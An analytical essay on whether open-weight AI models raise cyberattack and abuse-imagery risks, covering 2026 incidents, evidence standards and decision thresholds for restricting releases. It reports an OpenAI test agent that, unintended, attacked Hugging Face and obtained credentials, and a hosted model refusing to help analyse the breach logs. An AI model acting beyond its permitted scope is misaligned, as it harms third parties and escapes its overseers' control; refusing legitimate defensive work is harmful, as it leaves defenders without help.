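Two weeks later, on 21 and 22 October, a series of critical software flaws and break-ins became public, and people began calling it "Black October". By 27 October, the Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) was covering the argument about it.

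The most disruptive case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let a stranger run commands on a server, and *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) traces what went wrong. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, had found the flaws independently while working with closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The PHP developers planned to publish a fix on 22 October. After word leaked, they released it a day early, but attackers were already exploiting the flaws by then. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. The affected sites included those of Wikimedia and parts of the British government.

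An audit had already found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the PHP Foundation left it unfixed, partly because nobody could work out how to exploit it. AI seems to have supplied the missing exploit to researchers, who were using closed models. Some sceptics argued that the danger was overblown because AI-written exploits often require a server that is already badly set up.

GitLab, a program that many organisations use to store their code, had a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. According to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026), it affected versions that organisations run themselves, going back to 7.0. Someone tried to use it against Alpine Linux, a project that makes a free operating system. The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026) reports that the project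 rebuilt its server and found that upgrading GitLab had not been enough, because the underlying flaw was in Ruby, the language GitLab is written in.

*Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a new extortion group called n0n, which apparently broke into one maritime software supplier and reached its customers from there. In the same week, a hacker put malware on more than 26,700 servers at the Japanese hosting company Onamae, and others inserted a password stealer into LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to AI models. Cimpanu does not name an AI model in describing any of these attacks.

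The attack with the clearest role for AI was on the software company ConnectWise. *Octobre noir* (Le Fil IA, 2026), a summary that AI agents wrote from another newsletter, reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a China-aligned group. The group used ARTEX, an open framework for hacking with AI agents, against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations. It made about 2,900 login attempts a minute and in some cases gained privileged access in under three hours. The framework was open, but, as with the intrusion in Taiwan, the model is not named.

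GLM-5.3 could have played a part in some of this. Silcock warns that people now start using AI models to work backwards from a security fix to an exploit as soon as the fix appears. GLM-5.3 did this kind of work in the Firefox experiment, but closed models can do it too. For Black October, investigators and researchers named only the finders' closed models, and the attackers' models remained unknown.

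### Lambert reconsiders

On 25 October, in the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert and his colleague Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds. Five days later, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cybersecurity expert.

He withdrew the word "fine", or at least qualified it. He now expected an expensive, forced change in how people maintain software, and he gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted a new era of instability without calling it a catastrophe. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. He thought the chaos had so far mostly affected people who run large digital products. He also stressed that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example,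 to use the Firefox exploit, a criminal still has to get people to visit the malicious page.

Lambert's correction is fair-minded, but it is an odd response to the evidence. Nobody had connected Black October to an open-weight model, so it did not show that these models had caused more harm than he expected. If it gave him a reason to reconsider, it did so by showing how fragile the world's software is when attackers and researchers both have strong models, which he had said in April was one of the things he didn't know.

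### What the counts measure

The best numbers are for vulnerabilities that defenders disclose. Epoch AI's count of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. At the end of October, Lambert still described the growth in disclosed vulnerabilities as exponential.

The spike in Epoch AI's data came before GLM-5.2 was released, so GLM-5.2 can't have caused it. The spike coincides with Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic gave defenders up to $100 million in usage credits. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from extra searching. Results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, are some evidence for extra searching. Its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false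 alarms.

More disclosed flaws can also mean less danger. If defenders find 300 flaws in one month and 1,000 the next, and fix every one before an attacker uses it, everybody is safer even though the count has more than tripled. Judging marginal risk requires knowing how many flaws attackers exploited and how much the victims lost, and there is much less data on both.

Cimpanu reports that the group n0n launched in mid-September, about two weeks after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, and had listed more than 140 victims by 23 October. That would have made it the third most active ransomware group of the whole previous quarter. The timing is suggestive, but criminals move between groups, so a busy new one doesn't necessarily mean more ransomware overall. Lambert cites a report that the specialists who respond to break-ins were strained. They could have been busy with attacks or with urgent fixes,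 and he took the strain as a sign that the system was working. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals, with hackers suspected of stealing billions. Lambert was reluctant to read much into that because the industry has had huge thefts for years.

None of these counts separates attacks that used an open-weight model from the rest.

### Why before and after are hard to compare

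A good natural experiment changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. In 2026 almost nothing stayed still.

| Month | Open-weight models | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| April | | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders |
| June | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic releases Mythos 5; an export restriction hits its Claude Fable 5 |
| July | Kimi K3 | OpenAI's models breach Hugging Face |
| August | GLM-5.3 | Lambert writes of a run of attacks by unreleased closed models |
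| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro appears, with weights to follow | researchers using closed models find PHP2Shell |

The August entry comes from *Lessons from the hacks* (2026), in which Lambert discusses several cyberattacks by models that companies were still developing. Counting all AI-related incidents would include these and make open-weight models look more harmful that summer than they were. Politics can also raise the count. R Street Institute's *Freer is Safer* (2026) mentions a series of attacks on water utilities that officials and others linked to Iran, and those might have happened without any new model.

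The overlap between GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 prevents anyone from working out what each added, but the 2024 dispute was about open-weight models as a class. Closed models are a bigger problem, because they improved in the same months and attackers could use many of them.

Delays in discovering intrusions cause a different error, because they can hide a recent increase. Suppose attackers carry out 100 serious intrusions per month before a release and 200 per month after it, and that a quarter of intrusions are discovered within a month and four-fifths within six months. One month after the release, an analyst would know of at most 50 intrusions from the latest month, but 80 from the month six months earlier. Attacks would appear to have fallen when they had actually doubled.

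That was a problem for anyone judging GLM-5.3 in early October. Hackers had access to TiDB Cloud, a database service, from 9 September to 7 October, including the day Lambert wrote that little seemed to have changed. Nothing connects that break-in with GLM-5.3, but it shows how much an observer could have been missing.

Whether an attack counts as "severe" also depends on who is judging and what they measure. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, expects criminals to hack people with open-weight models and do billions of dollars in damage, which he treats as bad but survivable. Someone else could call the same losses a disaster. n0n demanded ransoms totalling $1.2 billion from its maritime victims, but most refused to pay, and the group published their data instead. An analyst could record this as $1.2 billion in ransom demands, a few million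 dollars in payments, or 40 organisations whose secrets are now public.

### What a fair test would fix beforehand

With no definition agreed in advance, each side could look at October and keep its opinion. To prevent that, the people making forecasts would need to write down the following before the next strong release:

1. the day on which the weights become public, since that is when the period starts;
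2. the harm they will count, such as organisations that lost data or had to stop work, and how large an increase would prove them wrong;
3. how long they will wait for attacks to come to light, with the same waiting time for the months before the release;
4. what they expect to happen without the release, given the existing trend and the closed models due in the same period;
5. what evidence will count as identifying the attacker's model, and how they will treat attacks where nobody can.

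The fourth item is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.ai had kept the weights private. Comparing different kinds of attack is a partial substitute. GLM-5.3 was a big advance in writing exploits but probably did much less for criminals who log in with stolen passwords. If break-ins through newly fixed flaws grew much faster after August than break-ins with stolen passwords, that would be some evidence that exploit-writing models were responsible. Attributing the difference to open weights would also require knowing how often the public closed models refused the same work.

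One such forecast might be that, within six months of the release, investigators will trace break-ins at 20 or more organisations to exploits written with a downloaded copy. Researchers who study forums could test for Saxe's underground market in a similar way, by counting the sellers who offer private access to GLM models and, given the example of Xanthorox, checking what those services really run on.

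### The Hugging Face breach

These tests leave out whatever good the same models do, and the case that advocates of open weights cite most often is about defence.

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI had intended. The AI researcher Andrew Ng describes the incident in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. The agent took tens of thousands of automated actions and gained access to some datasets and credentials. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs with a commercially hosted model, the model refused on safety grounds, presumably because records of an attack resemble an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send stolen credentials and other sensitive data to anyone else.

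Closed models had caused the attack and then refused to help respond to it. Ng concluded that open models make defence easier and so increase safety. Hugging Face had already argued in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* that open models give ordinary defenders the same kind of capability that attackers can get, instead of leaving it to a few rich organisations. After the breach, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

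Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, called that overstated. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. SaferAI had found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking test, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Such permissiveness worries Papadatos, but Hugging Face benefited from it.

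The breach shows that keeping weights private doesn't contain every danger, since OpenAI's system did damage without anyone outside the company needing a copy. How strong it is as evidence for the benefit of open weights depends, as with attacks, on what would have happened without GLM-5.2. Hugging Face might have used an older open-weight model, found a closed provider willing to help, or read the logs more slowly with ordinary tools. GLM-5.2 was also valuable for investigating the attack, not for stopping it. The refusal was a provider's choice, and providers can make exceptions for defenders they have checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The privacy is harder to replace, because a company in the middle of a breach has good reasons not to hand its secrets to another firm, and with an open-weight model it doesn't have to.

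A single case can't establish the net balance between attack and defence, and there are larger numbers on the defensive side. Z.ai reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). SC Media counts 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while Axios describes over 1,000 as critical and high, which would be more serious. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

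But Z.ai announced those discoveries two weeks before it published the weights. It could have found the flaws, reported them and run the scanning service while keeping GLM-5.3 private, just as Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws with a closed model. The defensive benefit of releasing the weights comes from what people then did with their own copies, such as checking programs without asking permission or examining logs they could not send elsewhere. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders in this way, but judge that its weak safeguards significantly increase what attackers can do.

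Finding a flaw is also only the first step in fixing it. Alpine Linux's volunteers, who know far more about servers than most hospitals do, left the vulnerability open even after upgrading GitLab.

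## Sexual images made with open models: a harm where the evidence was accepted

The counts of cyberattacks in 2026 don't separate those that used open-weight models from the rest, but researchers had roughly done this for sexual images by 2023. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence lacking for most kinds of misuse but accepted it for child sexual abuse material. They also judged that open models already added considerably to the risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. Rishi Bommasani, who led the paper with Kapoor, said in October 2024 in Tech Brew's *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?* that these two harms were largely the only ones with "incredibly comprehensive evidence of marginal risk".

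So the people who asked for better evidence about hacking thought that such evidence existed for sexual images made with open models. The evidence they accepted there is a fair standard for what they could ask of the evidence on cyberattacks.

### What convinced the researchers

Kapoor and colleagues gave full marks to only one study, the 2023 report *Generative ML and CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). The Stanford Internet Observatory wrote it with Thorn, a non-profit that works against the sexual exploitation of children. The report linked increasingly realistic abuse imagery to advances among hobbyists who build on open image models.

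To explain the score, Kapoor and colleagues first cited a baseline. On forums where offenders share such material, less than 1% of it was computer-generated and photorealistic. The report came out after Stable Diffusion, so if that share already included some of the model's output, older tools had produced even less. The report also gave evidence that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion and its variants, whose use the developer could not monitor. Finally, it described specific harms. Police trying to rescue abused children lose time on children who don't exist, offenders can pass off real photographs as fakes, and people can make new images of past victims.

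NTIA reached the same conclusion in July 2024. Its *Societal Risks and Well-Being* found that open models had increased the risk compared with both closed models and existing technology, two comparisons that most studies of cyberattacks leave out. NTIA found this even though the models concerned, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 with its 860 million parameters, were below the report's threshold of 10 billion.

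None of this required a randomised trial, which would have been unethical to run. Kapoor and colleagues gave the top score without citing a direct comparison with what offenders could have got from closed models, although they marked other studies down for lacking one. Here the comparison was easy to infer. Realistic computer-generated material had been rare, most of the new material came from one family of open models, and the main closed services tried to block it, so an offender without Stable Diffusion had few good alternatives.

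### The counts since then

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, began monitoring AI-generated imagery in early 2023. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, and its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that this was 14% more than in 2024. The newest figure, in bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), is 6,310 images in six months. The trend is less steady when images and videos are counted separately. The 2024 figure for images is calculated from the 14% rise and assumes that the IWF counted in the same way in both years.

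| Period | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not given |

The number of images apparently fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from almost none to thousands. Someone who tracked only images would have thought the problem was shrinking. The IWF also counts only what its analysts find and assess, so its total can change when they look in different places.

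In the interview, Bommasani cited a much steeper rise, crediting the IWF with a statistic that the volume of child sexual abuse material on the internet had grown about tenfold in a year or a year and a half. He probably meant the AI-generated part, because the IWF still describes that part as comparatively small, and if AI had multiplied the total by ten, most of it would now be AI-generated. For 2024, the IWF recorded a 380% rise in actionable AI-related reports, nearly a fivefold increase.

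These counts also don't separate the images by model. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), the IWF labels images as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes in the image or a victim's own statement. Either sign can show that AI was involved, but not which model was used. The recent figures therefore show that the harm is growing, but the evidence linking it to open models still comes mainly from the earlier research.

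### The same questions about hacking

A picture often doesn't reveal the tool that made it, so images were not automatically an easy case. The IWF reports that current synthetic material can look like amateur photography, and that its analysts often recognise it as such only because they know the victim's face from earlier images.

Researchers identified the tools largely from offenders' forum discussions and from the modified copies of open models that people shared. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, which presents an analysis by Thorn, names Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a model made with good intentions that others can adapt for abuse. A copy adapted for this purpose is itself evidence, because its maker must have had the weights and it has no legitimate use. That is why Britain could outlaw adapting or distributing such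 models without banning image generators in general. A copy of a language model trained for hacking is much weaker evidence, because security testers also want such models.

Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, judged that closed models' safeguards were "relatively more effective" against sexual images than against other misuse, and that monitoring could deter people from making them, especially images of real people. The harm of an abusive image is in the picture itself, so the company's filter can examine it, whereas malicious requests for phishing emails or network tests look much like legitimate ones. Anthropic's tests of Claude suggested that this difference has since narrowed for writing exploits.

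Closed models did not always refuse to make sexual images either. NTIA notes that a closed model produced the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024, but it still found that most such content came from open models.

Before generative AI, according to NTIA, synthetic sexual images of children were mostly unrealistic, such as drawings in the style of Japanese animation. Older tools worked better for sexual images of adults. Photoshop could produce convincing ones, though this took skill and a lot of time, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that used cruder AI to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. The availability of these older tools is one reason the evidence on adults was weaker. The study Kapoor and colleagues scored, Lakatos (2023), found tens of millions of visitors to sites offering such images and showed that open models were driving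 the growth, but did not establish how much of the demand older tools would have met.

Hackers had far better substitutes for AI than people making sexual images did. For example, ordinary scripts could do much of the FortiGate and Zhuhai attackers' work. The closest parallel to the images is the Firefox experiment, because attacks like that used to take rare expertise. But that was a test by researchers, and no one has counted the criminals who carry out such attacks.

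Images are also easier to count, because analysts can check each one against a legal definition and add up those that meet it. Intrusions range from a clumsy attack on a neglected server to a long campaign by a foreign government, and Bommasani told Tech Brew that the relevant evidence is vastly different for each. He said an open model may add little for a government, because the government might be able to build one itself.

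Even so, the number of images is only a rough measure of the harm, since hundreds may show one child. Victims' reports are a closer measure. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children who believed somebody had faked a sexual image of them made 420 reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these reports may involve ordinary photo editing rather than AI.

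### When a closed service made the images

The case for blaming open models depended on closed services refusing to make sexual images, but at the end of 2025 one closed service, Grok, largely didn't refuse. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it can post pictures on his social network X. From late December, huge numbers of users asked it to undress people in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

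Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit. The Center examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok generated over 11 days, and estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true number anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age or content. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 2% of a different set of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times the Center's share of 0.5%, but it includes pictures that were not sexual, and it relied on another AI model to judge people's ages.

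Most of these images were not of a kind that the IWF counts. But The Guardian's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the IWF found criminal images of children on a dark-web forum. The images appeared to come from Grok, which the forum's users had boasted of using. Bloomberg's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that the IWF had found nothing so clearly illegal from Grok on X itself. Offenders' own statements had also helped link earlier material to open models, so anyone who accepts such statements as evidence against Stable Diffusion should accept them against Grok.

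The earlier finding compared open models with the closed services of 2023, so Grok doesn't refute it, but Grok does change the baseline for a new comparison. If a closed service will make an image on request, an open model adds little for the person who wants that image. The IWF's count for the first half of 2026 includes the weeks when Grok was least restricted, so it isn't good evidence that open models caused the whole increase.

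The 2023 brief treated strong safeguards as an advantage of closed models, but a closed model has them only if the company chooses to add them. For hacking as well as for images, open models should be compared with the most permissive closed service a person can use, which may be far more permissive than the average one.

But a closed service can change its rules. Newswav reports that X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, 16 days after launching it. However, Engadget reported that Grok's separate app still undressed people in photographs, and in June IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform. Regulators still had a company to pursue, and Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, published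 an update on its Grok investigation in October. No one can impose new restrictions on the existing copies of Stable Diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping such models from spreading was generally infeasible, because they run on ordinary consumer devices, and favoured action against copies tailored for abuse.

### Whether hacking can meet the same standard

Bommasani acknowledged in the interview that clear evidence of malicious use is very rare. With election interference, for example, people may know that it is happening without knowing who is behind it or whether they used a language model. Intrusions are similarly hard to trace, since the malicious code may not show which model wrote it. Counting a harm only when the tool is known would give more weight to the harms that are easiest to trace.

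But the images seldom showed which tool had made them either, so the lack of a trace in each attack does not by itself excuse the lack of evidence about attacks in general. Hughes and colleagues studied hackers' forums, as other researchers studied offenders' forums. Their findings, which cover ordinary cybercrime up to the end of 2025, went against the idea that open models were the main tool. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of the period since GLM-5.2.

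The method works much less well for state hackers and private criminal groups. People who trade abuse images have to show them to one another, and they also pass on their tools, but state hackers have no reason to do either.

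## How much evidence is needed before acting

Researchers will probably never trace every attack, so governments and AI developers have to decide about open weights on incomplete evidence. How much evidence they should require is a separate question from what the evidence shows. Kapoor and colleagues addressed only the second question when they judged in February 2024 that existing research could not characterise the marginal risk. NTIA's conclusion in July that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions also depends on how strong the case for a restriction has to be, so someone could accept every fact in its report and still reject that conclusion.

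### The case for evidence first

The demand for strong evidence became prominent during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". That month, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They feared that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

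In the meantime, the article called for studies of marginal risk for each kind of misuse, early warnings from laboratory tests and reports of real harm, and a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. A blueprint could help in the dispute over open weights, because people who disagree about whether a harm will occur can still agree on what to do if it does. But the article didn't provide one, and it didn't define "high".

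*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, applies a similar standard to open weights. It argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. On this view, estimating a risk involves judging the probability and severity of the harm and how confident anyone can be in the estimate. The article points out that society wouldn't accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm.

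This case rests partly on the essay's claim, made in August 2025, that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That was already doubtful for hacking, and it's no longer credible after the intrusions and tests of 2026. The principle might survive without that premise, but the essay doesn't specify the minimum level of confidence needed to act, so nobody can tell whether the newer evidence is sufficient.

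The comparison with groceries also makes an assumption about who bears the burden of proof. A company normally has to show that a new medicine is safe enough before selling it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a rule closer to this for advanced AI, under which developers should publish weights only with credible evidence that they can mitigate the risks. When the evidence is thin, the AI Frontiers rule permits the release, while the *Beyond the Binary* rule blocks it.

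### The case against waiting

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to a standard so high that governments neglect the risks that are hardest to study. Companies disclose problems selectively. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong after users found in 2023 that its Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* launched successfully nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

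Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The Surgeon General had reported a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. The comparison shows that people can demand evidence in bad faith, but it applies poorly to open-weight models. The tobacco industry was disputing studies that already existed, whereas hardly anyone has compared the harm from open-weight and closed models.

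Their point about conflicts of interest is stronger. Five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had industry ties that it didn't disclose, and one of them was Meta's vice president of AI research. Meta published open weights at the time, so it stood to gain from a high standard of proof for restrictions. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

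The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues concede that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registration of the most capable models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

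The two camps disagree less here than their rhetoric suggests. The AI Frontiers author would, if necessary, let governments require independent tests before release, shared results and a documented decision to publish. Such a rule could have supplied some of the comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues found missing. But some of the fifteen proposals would be less effective for open-weight models, because a developer can't report incidents involving copies it can't see or shut down systems it doesn't control. Testing before release is therefore more important for these models.

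People also disagree about what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), includes predictions, simulations and lessons from history as well as observed harm. They write that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm. Bommasani was also the first author of the 2024 article, so a "high evidentiary standard" need not mean waiting for victims. By this broader definition, the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 is evidence even though no criminal took part. However, the marginal risk of open weights is harder to predict than the harm from a nuclear explosion, because predicting it requires knowing what attackers would do without open weights.

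*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The dilemma is worse for open weights because reports of real attacks can arrive only after a release, when nobody can take the weights back.

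### What each mistake would cost

Philosophers of science use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of error when someone accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. That decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should require stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

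Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide whether doubtful growths on slides of rat livers were tumours. Counting them as tumours raises the chance of a false alarm, and leaving them out raises the chance of missing a real danger. Investigators of AI-assisted attacks face the same choice when they have signs that an attacker used an open-weight model but no proof of which one.

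Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. That is good advice for researchers who study marginal risk, but the people who decide still need a threshold for acting.

Suppose a government must choose whether to block the release of a model's weights. Blocking costs society 1 unit in lost benefits. If the government allows the release and the model turns out to be harmful, society loses 20 units. With a probability *p* of harm, the expected loss from allowing the release is 20*p*, so blocking is better when 20*p* is greater than 1, which means when *p* is above 5%. If a harmful release would cost only 2 units, blocking is better only when *p* is above 50%. In general:

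*probability above which blocking pays = cost of blocking ÷ cost of a harmful release*

So two officials can read the same studies, agree that the probability of harm is 10%, and still make opposite decisions. The one who expects a harmful release to do 20 units of damage blocks it, and the one who expects 2 units allows it. A new study that moved them both to 15% would change neither decision, so they would do better to discuss how bad the harm would be.

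The calculation assumes that blocking prevents all of the harm. If many attackers would use another model instead, blocking prevents only part of it, and the threshold rises.

| Cost of a harmful release | Blocking prevents all of the harm | Blocking prevents half | Blocking prevents a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 units | 50% | never pays | never pays |

Substitution therefore affects the decision even when everyone agrees a model is dangerous. At a probability of 10%, an official who thinks blocking would prevent only a quarter of a 20-unit harm should allow the release, while a colleague who thinks blocking would prevent all of the harm should block the release. They disagree about marginal risk, and better evidence about what attackers do after a refusal or a ban could resolve the disagreement.

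### What a restriction would cost

Advocates of open models think blocking their release would do much more harm than opponents assume, partly by hindering research. Scientists who study how a model works internally often need its weights, which an API doesn't provide. Open weights also let researchers repeat one another's experiments on a model that its developer can't change or withdraw.

Competition is another concern. The AI Frontiers author warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies they can't inspect. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models.

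Dependence on closed models also gives governments power over the people who use them. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) recounts how, on 12 June 2026, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, after Amazon had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it withdrew both models. People who have downloaded a model can't lose it this way. Critics of open release worry about this permanence, but it also guarantees that a hospital or ministry in another country can keep using the model.

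Privacy and defence overlap. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse a break-in without sending stolen credentials to another company. The Stimson Center essay argues that restricting access also takes Washington's effort away from repairing vulnerable systems, and notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the country's civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027. But the proposed cut doesn't show that restrictions come at the expense of repairs, since a government could fund both or neither.

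If these losses raise the harm from blocking a release from 1 unit to 3, the threshold for blocking it to prevent a 20-unit harm rises from 5% to 15%. But advocates should measure benefits as strictly as they want critics to measure harms. Many people who use an open-weight model could do the same work with a closed one. If a government blocked only the newest model, they could keep using older open-weight ones. The marginal benefit of a release is what people gain beyond what those alternatives offer, and there is little research on that either. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models and had to infer likely benefits from research on open science and ordinary open-source software.

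The drawbacks of restricting open-weight models can outweigh even a high estimate of their risk. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026, argues that most proposed defences against AI misuse fail once anyone can download the model. The writer nevertheless opposes regulating open-source AI today, because they see it as one of the few checks on the power of leading AI companies and fear that effective control would require something like global surveillance. This writer might support a ban if there were a less intrusive way to enforce it, but might not be persuaded by more evidence of danger.

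### When a release can't be undone

Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can stop many casual users by removing a dangerous model, but that determined people can still get it from anyone who kept a copy. A developer that holds weights back, by contrast, can publish them later. This difference can justify delaying a release even when it doesn't justify restricting it permanently.

Suppose again that blocking costs 1 unit and a harmful release costs 20, but the probability of harm is only 4%. Releasing the model now has an expected cost of 0.8 units, which is better than blocking it. Now suppose that a month's delay for testing costs 0.1 units, and that the developer will withhold the weights if the tests show the model to be harmful. If the tests always recognise a harmful model and never raise a false alarm, the expected cost is:

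*0.1 for the delay + 4% × 1 for withholding a harmful model = 0.14*

If the tests miss half of all harmful models, the expected loss is 0.52 units, still below 0.8. The delay is worthwhile unless the tests catch fewer than about 13% of harmful models. So even fairly poor tests can justify a short delay, provided the developer would actually keep the weights private if the results were bad.

Delaying a release is less useful when the danger depends on how attackers behave, because laboratory tests can't reveal that. Developers can learn something about attackers' behaviour by first offering the model through an API, where they can monitor users and withdraw access. They would see which requests people make and how often people get round the safeguards, but not what people would do with private copies.

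Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. It is some evidence of safety, but weak, for the same reason that finding no cases is weak evidence that there were few attacks. It also applies mostly to past models. If the next model can do something that no earlier one could, years without a catastrophe are little evidence about its risk.

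The harm from a release can shrink over time, as defenders fix the flaws that the model is good at exploiting. Some harms from restriction are permanent too, since nobody can recover a year of lost research. The irreversibility of a release is a reason for more caution about open weights, but it doesn't determine how much more.

### The moving baseline

Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and every open release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose a regulator permits any release that adds no more than 5 units of expected harm beyond the models already available. Ten models come out one after another, each adding 2 units. The rule allows all ten, and society ends up with 20 units of added expected harm, which it might not have accepted from a single release. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped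 to write, includes the same warning. NTIA's comparison with models already released has this weakness.

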